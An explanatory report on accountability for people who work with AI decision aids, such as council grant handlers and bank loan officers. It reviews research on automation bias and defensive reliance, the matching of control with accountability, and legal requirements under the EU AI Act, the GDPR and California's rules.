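*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research and concludes that people are most likely to think hard and criticise their own reasoning when they learn they are accountable before they form an opinion and the audience is of a particular kind. The examples here apply these conditions to the council office.

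| Condition | An arrangement that meets it | An arrangement that does not |
|---|---|---|
| People know in advance | Handlers know from the start that a reviewer may ask about any award | A manager asks for reasons after a complaint |
| They do not know the audience's views | The reviewer gives no opinion on the case until the handler has explained the decision | The manager praises handlers who rarely override the system |
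| The audience wants accuracy | The reviewer asks whether the award was right | The manager asks whether the queue is clear |
| The audience cares more about how people decided than about a particular result | The reviewer asks what the handler checked | The manager asks why payments went up |
| The audience is well informed | The reviewer has decided many such claims | The reviewer has never read a claim file |
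| The audience has a legitimate reason to ask | Reviews are a normal part of the job and cover everybody | A manager singles out a handler after an argument |

In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock added that people need to respect the audience and must not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done. He also said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, which should worry an employer whose only plan is a line in the job description making the handler "fully accountable" for every award.

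Some of the conditions are hard to maintain. After thirty conversations with the same reviewer, a handler will know that this reviewer distrusts old payslips but doesn't mind missing bank statements. The office could rotate reviewers, but a reviewer from outside the team may know less about the claims. Most of this research also concerns people answering to other people with no machine involved. Wilkins points out in a thesis on the subject that it is unclear whether the findings apply to work with automation.

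### Answering for the method or for the result

People can be held accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). The handler explains which documents they checked and why they believed the payslip under process accountability, while under outcome accountability the office asks only whether the award was right.

Researchers long favoured process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews the experiments that emphasise its benefits, along with their blind spots. People who answer only for results may think less well because they are anxious, or keep putting money into a failing plan to avoid admitting a mistake. Judging them by results can also mean blaming them for bad luck, which is unfair. Tetlock and Mellers add that people can manipulate outcome measures. Managers at the food company Heinz, who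 got bonuses only if earnings rose each year, shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services they had not yet received. A handler judged on accuracy could similarly pick the easy claims.

People can also game process accountability by going through the approved steps for show. A handler can tick "payslip checked" without looking at the payslip. Tetlock and Mellers warn that such systems can turn into rituals, and that people may work to convince their superiors that their methods are rigorous instead of trying to understand the case.

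In the largest comparison, outcome accountability did better. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned 1,850 people in a forecasting tournament to answer for their accuracy, their methods or both. Over ten months, they could forecast up to 137 world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Everyone first had the same training in good forecasting practice. The score for methods depended partly on behaviour, such as how often people updated their forecasts, and partly on how useful other forecasters found their written reasons.

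The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for completely wrong ones:

Brier score = sum over the possible outcomes of (probability given to the outcome − what happened)²

Here "what happened" is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Someone who gave a 75% chance to an event that then occurred would score (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125.

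| What people answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 |
| Both | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

On questions with two possible answers, a forecaster would get roughly these scores by always giving the actual outcome a probability of 63%, 61% or 59%, respectively, so the differences are real but modest. The advantage of outcome accountability grew over time, which fits the researchers' view that it leaves people free to find out what works. Process accountability made people better at passing on what they knew, as shown by how much more their written reasons improved other people's forecasts.

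Feedback could explain part of the result. People who answered for outcomes got an accuracy score whenever a question closed, about three times a month. People who answered for process learned what had happened and got a monthly process score, but no detailed accuracy scores until the end. Forecasters in the tournament with no accountability at all did much worse, at 0.411. But they also got no feedback, and the researchers had recruited them separately, so that gap is weak evidence that accountability itself helped.

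Chang and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments mostly lasted one session and used tasks where good practice reliably leads to good answers. Hardship grants resemble those tasks to some extent, unlike world politics, because the rules change slowly and a handler who checks the right documents will usually reach the right award. But every question in the tournament eventually got an answer, whereas nobody learns the true outcome of most refused claims. The council could reasonably ask handlers to account for their method in ordinary cases, and for their accuracy in the sample that senior staff decide afresh. The accuracy scores would then show whether the approved method works well.

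### Three tests with automated aids

Experiments that combined accountability with automated aids have had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used flight simulations to test whether accountability reduces automation bias. People held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to rely on the aid uncritically and made fewer errors.

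The same researchers had less success with professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested "glass cockpit" pilots, who fly with computer displays, on simulated flights with opportunities for omission and commission errors. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

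The researchers looked for this link between feeling accountable and checking more only after the main comparison had failed. They could not randomly assign a feeling, so the link may exist because careful pilots both check more and feel more accountable. Felt accountability is still a plausible reason why the instruction did so little. A professional pilot already answers to passengers, an airline and a regulator, so a researcher's request to justify a simulated flight adds little.

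In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in recruitment. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs with the help of an AI system's ratings. The system had overrated two applicants for each job and underrated a third, whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles. They had up to ten minutes per job.

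Everyone received basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that it was therefore essential to verify the ratings. Another read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would later have to answer questions about their reasoning. Each cell in the table gives the average for the first job, then for the second.

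| Instructions | Detailed profile pages opened | Chatbot interview pages opened | Right applicants chosen, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 and 8.4 | 1.4 and 1.2 | 4.10 and 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 and 14.8 | 2.8 and 2.3 | 4.39 and 4.39 |
| Notice of responsibility | 10.5 and 9.9 | 1.7 and 1.8 | 4.16 and 4.19 |

The warning significantly increased four of the eighteen measures of checking, while the notice of responsibility significantly increased none. For the second job, the significant increases were all in time and clicks on the chatbot interviews, which could not reveal the planted errors. Neither instruction led people to choose significantly better applicants. People who had read the warning rated their own decisions more highly, but two of the four questions behind that rating were about how thoroughly they had checked.

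These results are too uncertain to show that warnings work and accountability does not. For the first job, the estimated effect of the notice ranged from about four fewer detailed pages to eight more, so a useful effect is quite possible. The gap of nearly five pages between the two instructed groups could also be due to chance. Decisions had little room to improve, because people with only the basic instructions already chose more than four of the five right applicants.

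One possible reason accountability helped in the flight simulations but not here is that people had to answer for different things. Skitka and colleagues held people accountable for performance or accuracy, while Kupfer and colleagues' notice emphasised a legal duty, which participants could feel they had met by opening a few profiles. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people may improve when they answer for the process but not when they answer for the outcome. This fits their own experiment poorly, since they told participants to expect questions about their reasoning. Their other suggestion, which seems better, is that the comparison group may have felt accountable too, because participants in experiments already expect somebody to evaluate them.

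The participants expected questions, but they also had no particular reason to think that a knowledgeable person would read the answers or care about them. This is weak accountability by Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, even though it came before the decision.

In the checking model, the warning seems to have raised people's estimate of e, the chance that the AI was wrong. The notice was supposed to raise L, but a student loses nothing by picking the wrong candidate for a fictional marketing manager job. Kupfer and colleagues also describe a flight-simulation study in which people who were taught about automation bias and told to verify the system did better than people who were only prompted to verify it. People seem to respond better to a reason for checking than to an order to check. The obvious course for an employer is to combine the warning and the notice by telling handlers which mistakes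 the system makes and who will ask them about their decisions.

### When following the AI is easier to defend

Defensive reliance means following the AI because that choice will be easier to justify, even when the decision-maker thinks the AI is probably wrong. Following an AI because it is usually right is not defensive reliance, though the two look the same to an observer.

The effect of blame on a yes-or-no decision is easy to calculate. Let q be the handler's estimate of the chance that the system is wrong, O the blame for a wrong override, and F the blame for wrongly accepting the system's answer. Overriding risks blame of (1 − q) × O and accepting risks q × F, so overriding is safer for the handler only when

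q > O / (O + F)

If wrongly accepting the system's answer and wrongly overriding it attract the same blame, a handler who wants to minimise blame should override whenever the system is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override attracts three times as much blame, the handler should wait until they are 75% sure the system is wrong. Suppose the handler correctly judges that the system has a 60% chance of being wrong on each of 100 claims. Accepting its answers produces about 60 wrong decisions, and overriding them produces about 40. But the wrong overrides would bring the handler twice as much blame in total, so the handler accepts the answers and about 20 more applicants get the wrong decision.

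A high bar for overriding can also prevent mistakes. Dell'Acqua's recruiters overruled the better of their two imperfect systems too often, and fear of blame might have improved their results. But if the council punishes handlers only for the errors they let through, they will override more, including when the system is right. Tetlock and Mellers make a similar point about intelligence analysts, who can respond to pressure by tolerating more false alarms or more misses without getting better at telling real threats from false ones.

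Experiments on legal liability suggest that O can be larger than F. In a 2021 study by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2,000 American adults judged a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. When the AI recommended standard care, the physician was safer from liability by accepting the advice than by rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, a physician who rejected it and gave standard care got no similar protection. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, people acting as jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it than if the AI had also missed it.

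Jurors see only cases where something went wrong. If a radiologist rightly ignores a false alarm, the patient avoids an unnecessary scan and nobody sues. Professionals who think about lawsuits will therefore hear much more about colleagues who ignored correct advice than about those who ignored bad advice. However, these experiments measured observers' judgements, so they don't show how much physicians change their decisions in response.

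People may also punish the act of going against advice. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested this with real money. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by a person or GPT-4. For each possible combination of advice and choice, 633 Americans could then spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and the decision-maker lost three points for every point they spent.

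| Advice received | Points spent punishing a selfish choice |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| Be selfish | 4.34 |
| Be generous | 6.12 |

Evaluators punished selfish behaviour about a fifth less when it followed selfish advice, and about an eighth more when it went against generous advice. These effects did not differ significantly between advice from a person and advice from the AI. Evaluators even punished generous people slightly more if they had gone against selfish advice than if they had followed generous advice, which would be odd if only the result mattered to them.

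This supports part of the case for defensive reliance. But the choice in the study was a moral one, and ignoring generous advice to act selfishly shows something about a person's motives. A handler who overrides the system because of an old payslip is making a factual judgement, and colleagues might see a mistake as an honest one. Following the AI also gave only partial protection, since evaluators still placed nearly two thirds of the responsibility on the decision-maker. Courts can be harsher, and following a machine is a poor defence when checking it was plainly part of the job. Leib and colleagues recount that lawyers have paid fines of $1,000 to $15,000 for relying on AI-generated advice.

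An employer can bring O and F closer together by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, instead of only for overrides, which would also help with effort. Reviewers could also judge a decision on what the handler knew at the time, before they learn how it turned out. And the office could publicise good overrides as well as bad ones, provided the handlers had the authority to make them.

### Feeling that the work is one's own

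Pilots who felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation, but the study doesn't show whether feeling accountable was the reason. Feeling accountable is close to feeling ownership, which a person can have without any formal accountability. For example, a handler may feel personally responsible for a family's rent even if no manager will ever ask about it.

For *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own and one that did not. Of the 117 people who began the survey in August 2026, 52 completed it. Most were heavy users of AI from the researchers' own professional networks, so the survey is better for suggesting ideas than for measuring how common an experience is.

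People tended to disown work when they had only approved what the AI produced. One person wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." They kept a sense of ownership when they had led the work, gone through several versions or rewritten the result. Rejecting bad output could also strengthen that sense, because it showed people what they wanted. One person felt "definitely" more ownership because the AI had failed so badly.

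Some people who had personalised their AI with samples of their writing and instructions about tone said this preserved their ownership of the text. Others found that the text still lacked their point of view. Personalisation could also have a drawback for written decisions such as the council's letters, because a letter in the handler's own style may feel like the handler's work even if the handler never examined the award.

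People could feel ownership of a task they could not have done alone. 42% said they could definitely have done their high-ownership task without AI, compared with 63% for their low-ownership task. Two people who had long wanted to make illustrated books but could not draw felt strongly that the results were theirs. Many of the low-ownership tasks were routine emails and formatting that people could easily have done but preferred to hand over.

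People needed to understand the result to feel responsible for it. One person who understood little of their AI-written code did not feel responsible for it and would be annoyed to have to fix it. An employer could still hold that person accountable for every line, but they would probably end up defending the code in a meeting without being able to repair it.

The survey cannot establish that iterating or rejecting creates ownership. People may put more work into tasks they already care about, and one respondent said they would rather not have had to do the task they disowned. Most of the examples also involved making something, where many versions are acceptable and a person can add something of their own to each. Decisions about hardship grants have a right answer much more often. A handler who rejects a correct award to feel in charge gains some ownership but harms the applicant.

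Some people were also proud of a result but hid the AI's contribution because they feared that others would give them no credit. A reviewer who does not know what the AI contributed cannot tell whose judgement they are examining. The council could record the AI's contribution automatically, so that people would not have to disclose it themselves.

It could also look for parts of the work where a handler's changes do no harm. The system might propose the award and list the evidence, while the handler writes the letter explaining the award to the applicant. The letter would be the handler's own work, even when the amount came from the system. To write it, the handler would have to understand why the award is right, and might notice when it is not.

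## Matching accountability with the power to act

A handler who writes the letter has to explain the award but may have no power to change it. Employers can easily create jobs like this by accident when they name somebody to answer for each decision but leave the power over it with a manager, a data team or a software supplier.

Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) argue in *Taming artificial intelligence* that separating control from accountability makes AI riskier. They say people have control when they understand a situation, can predict what will happen and can influence the result. Control enables people to get good results, and accountability motivates them to use that control for the organisation's purposes as well as their own. The same people should therefore have both.

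The checking model, in which a check is worth e × d × L to the checker, shows why control and accountability cannot replace each other. Control mainly determines d, the chance that a check fixes an error, and accountability mainly determines L, the checker's own loss if the error stands. Suppose a bank's AI system gets 5% of loan decisions wrong (e = 0.05), and a check takes €15 worth of someone's time.

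| Who might check | d | L | Value of a check to that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer who can see the file, change the decision and must answer for it | 60% | €2,000 | €60 |
| An officer who must answer for it but can see and change very little | 5% | €2,000 | €5 |
| A manager who could fix errors but never answers for them | 60% | €0 | €0 |

Only the officer with both control and accountability has a reason to check. The bank might respond by blaming the powerless officer four times as much. Each check would then be worth €20 to that officer, who would start checking everything. Checking 100 applications would take €1,500 worth of time and fix an average of 0.25 errors out of five.

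### Accountability without control, and control without accountability

People who must answer for things they cannot control are motivated to prevent errors but have little power to do so. They may also be under more strain. Grote and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Hall and colleagues, which found that accountability put people under less strain when they had more freedom in their work.

People who have control but no accountability can prevent errors, but they may put their own interests first. For example, a head of lending who wants to meet a sales target could lower the score that applicants need, leaving officers to deal with the borrowers who cannot repay.

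The two mismatches often go together, because someone who has control can pass accountability to someone who doesn't. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person who ends up with the blame to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system they could not fully control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

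In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was responsible for watching the road and taking over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking during automated driving and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

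The board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its safety drivers and doing too little about automation complacency. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

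Vasquez deserved some of the blame, because she could brake and steer, and would probably have had time to do so if she had been looking. But Uber chose the software, disabled the car's automatic braking, put only one driver in the car, and required her to watch the road while the car nearly always drove safely without her help. Bainbridge had warned 35 years earlier that people cannot do this kind of watching for long. Only Vasquez received a criminal penalty, although she had the least influence over Uber's choices.

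The pilots had even less control in the Boeing 737 Max crashes, which Grote and colleagues also mention, because they were unable to override the flawed software. In each case, an accident investigator could reasonably ask what the person at the controls could have done differently, and then who had decided how much control that person had.

### Who should answer as systems become harder to control

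Grote and colleagues think who should be held accountable depends on a system's "autonomous adaptivity", roughly how far it changes its own behaviour by learning from data. The more a system does this, the less its users can understand and predict it, and eventually its developers struggle to do so too. Accountability should then move away from the users.

| | Low adaptivity | Medium adaptivity | High adaptivity |
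|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A scoring formula with few parameters | A complex model that developers freeze after training | A neural network that keeps learning from new data |
| Who controls the results | Users, if they can understand the system and make the final decision | Users in part at best, and developers in part | Developers in part, and users not at all |
| Who answers for the results | Users | Developers | Developers |
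| Who answers for how the system works | Developers | Developers | Developers if they can get enough control, and otherwise their senior management |
| What senior management answers for | Giving users and developers enough authority | Supporting developers and stopping users from misusing the control they still have | Monitoring and feedback, so that the organisation keeps learning |

The people in the table should be accountable only if the conditions for their control exist. Before a bank can hold its loan officers responsible for decisions made with a simple scoring formula, it has to let them see how the formula works and depart from its answer.

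Developers who answer for results have good reason to keep their systems manageable. They can freeze a system once it is accurate enough, so that it doesn't change while people are using it. They can also choose a simpler method. According to a study by Jain, most of the teams that built chatbots for an Amazon Alexa competition used mainly scripted rules instead of large language models, which helped them keep conversations socially acceptable. Developers can also set an operating envelope, meaning limits on when the system may decide and what it may do. For example, they might restrict a face recognition system to well-lit photographs if they trained it only on those.

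Senior managers sometimes push developers to the limits of what they understand without giving them an adequate way to test the result. The developers have then lost control too, and the managers who made that choice should answer for it.

This is a sensible default, but adaptivity is only one reason a system may be hard to control. Freezing a large neural network makes it more predictable, but the network can still be impossible to explain.

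Users may also be able to check an answer without understanding the system that produced it. A loan officer can call an applicant's employer, and a doctor can order a biopsy. Where people can check a case independently and have time to do so, it is fair to hold them responsible for that decision, even if the system is very complex. Some errors appear only across thousands of cases. If a system is slightly too strict with self-employed applicants, no single officer is likely to notice, so the developers and managers who see the totals should be responsible for it.

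The medium column also gives users some control but no accountability for results, which is one of the mismatches to avoid according to the theory. Grote and colleagues want senior management to prevent abuse through performance management, for example by specifying what people may use the system for. In practice, this makes users accountable for how they use the system, but not for everything it produces. That seems right, but the table would have been clearer if it had included this distinction.

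### Six propositions that need testing

The theory has six propositions. In plainer words, they are:

1. Matching control with accountability enables and motivates developers and users to get good results and avoid bad ones, which reduces the risks of AI.
2. A match is more likely if people consider early, and together, how adaptive a system will be and what that does to each group's control and accountability.
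3. A match is more likely under decentralised governance, in which the people and firms involved make the rules jointly instead of leaving them to one firm's management.
4. A match is more likely if they negotiate for joint gains than if each treats another's gain as its own loss.
5. They are more likely to negotiate for joint gains if they share a lot of information and try to see the matter from each other's side.
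6. They are more likely to do so, even when some have much more power than others, if everybody accepts accountability for reducing risk as a shared norm.

Grote and colleagues support these with earlier research and examples, and ask others to test them. In one example, researchers worked with a public health agency on an AI tool for tracing Covid-19 contacts. After long consultation, they chose a model that everybody involved could understand over a slightly more accurate but much more complex one. This shows that such negotiations can happen, but not that the simpler model led to better tracing. A small loss of accuracy can matter when a tool handles thousands of cases.

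The last proposition seems the most doubtful. A powerful supplier has little reason to accept more accountability if its customers have no alternative. Grote and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing Uber's refusal to disclose how its algorithms match drivers with customers and evaluate drivers' performance. They hope that powerful firms will see that cooperation reduces their own legal and reputational risks. Some may, but a firm that can already pass those risks to others has less to gain from cooperating. The theory also leaves out market pressure and legal requirements, which might influence a supplier more than a shared norm would.

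An employer could test the first proposition fairly directly. A bank with many branches could randomly assign its officers to get more power over decisions, a regular review of their decisions, both or neither. If the theory is right, officers with both should make the best decisions, and the review should help much more when officers also have the power to act on what they learn from it. The bank would have to measure how often the final decisions were right.

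### Repairing a loan officer's job

Suppose this bank operates in the European Union, and its AI system recommends whether to approve each personal loan. An officer handles 60 applications a day, sees a score with a few lines of reasons, and signs the letter to the applicant. The system estimates income from the last three months of bank statements, so it underestimates the income of anyone just back from parental leave.

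| Power or duty | Who has it now | Mismatch | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the inputs | The bank's data team | The officer must defend an income figure they cannot see | Show the officer the figure and the documents behind it |
| Overriding a decision | The branch manager, when an officer asks | The manager can block a correct override without answering for it | Officers decide alone on loans up to €20,000; above that, a manager who blocks an override signs the letter |
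| Stopping the system | The head of lending, who sees only monthly totals | The people who notice a fault cannot act on it | Officers can send a type of case to manual review, and the head of lending must decide within a day whether to go further |
| Getting the system corrected | The supplier | The supplier can leave a fault alone while officers deal with the complaints | The contract sets deadlines, and a named manager at the bank answers for unresolved faults |
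| Answering for the result | The officer | The officer takes the blame for things that other people control | Officers answer for their own judgement, the named manager for the system's errors, and senior management for workload and training |

A nurse who returned from leave a month ago applies for €8,000. At present, the officer sees only "insufficient income". The officer suspects a mistake and asks the branch manager for an override. The manager says no because the branch has already had more overrides this month than head office likes. The officer signs the refusal. When the nurse complains, the complaint goes on the officer's record.

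After the repairs, the officer sees that the system estimated the nurse's income at €900 a month, but the latest payslip shows €2,800. The officer approves the loan and sends similar applications to manual review. The head of lending and the named manager have wider powers, so the head of lending keeps those applications there until the supplier fixes the fault, and the manager has somebody review the applications that the bank refused for the same reason.

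Officers can use their right to override the AI only if they have time to check each case. If a careful check takes 20 minutes, an officer can do 21 in a seven-hour day. An officer with 60 applications a day can therefore use that right in only about a third of them, even if the job description grants it for all. The bank should reduce the workload or make somebody else accountable for the cases that nobody examines properly.

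Officers also need to know which mistakes the system tends to make, how to check income from unusual sources, and when the system is likely to be right and they are likely to be wrong. If their training covered only how to operate the system, they would have the authority to override it but not the skill to do so well.

Users also need protection. Where they are supposed to be in control, Grote and colleagues say, organisations can make sure that nobody punishes them for overriding the system and can encourage them to ask for changes when problems emerge. In the opinion article *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) argues that current arrangements penalise the person who overrides. She offers little evidence about how common this is, but a bank could plausibly do it without meaning to.

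If the bank warns officers for each wrong override but not for accepting a wrong recommendation, an officer who is right in 60 out of 100 overrides improves the bank's results but gets 40 warnings, while a colleague who accepts every recommendation gets none.

The bank could protect an officer from punishment for an override if they looked at the relevant documents, followed its lending rules and recorded an honest reason at the time, even if the borrower later defaults. The bank should still review the results. If only 30 of the 100 overrides had been right, the officer would have made the bank's decisions worse. The bank should then offer training or limit the officer's authority to the kinds of case they judge well. Protection should not cover an officer who approves loans for friends or refuses people out of prejudice.

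Officers who can openly override the system also have less reason to manipulate its inputs, as some loan officers did in Strich and colleagues' case study.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules impose different requirements on the person who works with the bank's system or one like it, and each leaves the employer a lot to decide.

| Rule | What the person must have or do | What it leaves to the employer |
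|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The means to understand, interpret, override and stop the system | How to organise the work so that people use those means |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Competence, training, authority and support | Who does the job, how many cases they get and how their manager judges them |
| GDPR, Article 22, with regulators' guidelines | The authority and competence to change the decision, after considering all the relevant data | How to make the review influence decisions, and how to prove that it does |
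| California's rules on automated decisions | The ability to interpret the output, a real analysis of it and of other relevant information, and the authority to change the decision | Training, time for each case and checks on whether the analysis is any good |

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from those that detect financial fraud. Article 14 mainly requires the company that develops such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Unusually for a law, the article also says they must be able to remain aware of automation bias. But a warning on the screen can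 make people aware of automation bias without preventing it, and Skitka's students followed their aid even though they knew it could fail.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, here the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The bank must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The two articles come close to meeting Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight, although a law cannot make overseers want to do the job well.

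The Act was originally due to apply these duties from August 2026. Lawmakers have since postponed them, and McClune gives December 2027 as the date by which most global companies must comply. As of December 2026, a bank therefore has about a year to prepare.

Article 26 describes the qualities the person in the loop needs, so McClune is only partly right to complain that nobody says exactly who that person is or how to comply. But the article leaves banks free to organise their own staff, so a bank could appoint a competent, well-trained officer with full authority and then give them 60 applications a day. The officer might argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the article does not say how much time is enough.

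#### Article 22 of the GDPR and the Uber ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but people can then demand human intervention and contest the result.

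A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having somebody approve each decision. European regulators anticipated this. Under their guidelines, human involvement must be meaningful and not merely symbolic, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*).

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard in 2023 to Uber, which had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Software flagged the drivers using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team had to agree before the company closed an account. In March 2021 a lower court had accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to a summary by the law firm De Clercq.

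On 4 April 2023 the appeal court reached the opposite conclusion for three of the drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* recounts that Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anybody had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a first warning and then decided whether to close the account permanently.

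The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court considered the interview enough to make real human involvement plausible.

Uber's procedure looked quite strong on paper. Two trained people had to agree, and they were instructed to examine facts beyond the software's output. The court wanted evidence that these people had made a difference, not just that they had the formal power to say no. A bank would do well to record what its officers looked at, when they spoke to an applicant and which decisions changed as a result. But evidence of a conversation does not prove good judgement, since a company could interview everybody and still follow the software every time.

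Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, suggests that reviewers need the authority to reach a different outcome, an explanation of why the system flagged a person, and the time, training and standing to disagree. Hennis would also want reviewers to depart from the system often enough to prove that they can. That test is risky when the system is accurate, because a bank could pass it by rejecting good recommendations. Tests with deliberately planted errors would show more reliably whether reviewers can and do correct the system.

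In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other account deactivations. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that worked on the case, says that they involved a "complete absence of human intervention". They included temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. Hennis reports that Uber is appealing and says that people now take part in these decisions. The fine shows how expensive it can be to involve nobody, but the 2023 ruling is more useful to an employer who already involves a person and wants to know whether that person is doing enough.

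A case about Schufa, a German credit-scoring company, is even closer to the loan officer's job. In March 2023 an Advocate General, who advises the EU's highest court, argued that if a lender relies heavily on a credit score, the score itself counts as the automated decision, because the lender's own decision has become a formality (Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). The court reached a similar conclusion that December. A bank whose officers nearly always follow the score therefore cannot assume that their signatures take its decisions outside Article 22. When the score is very good, officers who follow it after examining each case may be exercising sound judgement, but the bank will need records to show that they did more than pass it on.

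Buying the system from a supplier doesn't remove the duty either. As Hennis points out, Article 22 applies to the organisation that decides about the person, and a contract can make the supplier responsible for testing and documentation but not for the bank's own review. The bank still needs the supplier's help, because officers can't consider all the relevant data if the supplier won't show them what the system used.

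#### California's definition

California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more precisely. Its rules cover technology that fully or substantially replaces humans in making significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, health care or loans. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. They must tell people about the technology in advance and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

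Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The definition is a good basis for a job description because it covers both what the person does and what they are allowed to do. An officer with full authority who clicks "approve" without reading anything would not meet it. The definition may matter more to recruiters than to loan officers, because California's privacy law exempts much of the customer data that banks handle under federal financial privacy law.

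Like Article 22, California's rules give an employer an incentive to say that a person is involved in a decision, because the rules don't cover decisions with real human involvement. The AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of a high-risk system even when a person makes every final decision, so the bank cannot avoid its duties by having someone sign off. Regulators who enforce the GDPR or the California rules should therefore be more suspicious of an employer's claim that its reviewers are fully in charge.

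None of these rules sets a minimum time for each case, and none specifically protects an officer whose reasonable override turns out badly. The bank could add both to its own policies. It could guarantee officers enough time to examine every case they sign for, and let them send the rest through unsigned when they don't have time to examine them all. For those unsigned cases, the letter to the applicant would have to say that nobody at the bank had reviewed the decision, and the bank would have to meet the legal conditions for automated decisions.

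## Colleagues and organisational routines

A bank that doubts whether one officer is enough can have a second officer check each decision, in the hope that one will catch what the other misses. But Uber required two people to agree before it closed a driver's account, and still could not show the Amsterdam court that they had influenced the outcome.

### Two people watching one aid

In a second NASA study, Skitka tested whether having a colleague reduces automation bias. The task was the same as in the single-operator study, but 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. Skitka told both students that they were responsible for monitoring. The automated aid again gave no prompt for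 six events and a wrong instruction for six others.

Pairs did no better than individuals on either kind of error. On average, crews of one or two missed 1.85 of the six events that had no prompt and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

The study could have overlooked a small benefit, but probably not a large one. Crews missed about 31% of the events without a prompt. If a lone student missed about that share and a co-pilot watched independently and equally well, the pair should have missed only about 10%. That difference would almost certainly have shown up with 48 crews of each kind. The co-pilots must have watched less carefully, missed many of the same events or failed to speak up.

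Skitka also varied the training and showed half the crews the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. One kind of training made a difference, but the word "Verify" did not.

| What the students learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people with such aids tend to make two kinds of error, which they can avoid | 2.59 |

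Students who learned about the errors followed significantly fewer wrong instructions than either of the other groups, but they still followed more than two in five. None of the training reduced the number of events that students missed. On this evidence, an employer who can afford either a second reviewer or an hour of training on typical errors would do better to start with the training. But the participants were students, and the co-pilots had sums to do. In a related NASA study, professional pilots in crews of two also made these errors, but the study had no lone pilots for comparison.

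### When reviewers miss the same errors

Diffusion of responsibility means people do less because they expect somebody else to act. The first reviewer relies on the second to catch mistakes, and the second assumes the first has already looked. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. Other research has found that people try harder in the presence of others, so adding a second reviewer could either reduce or increase effort.

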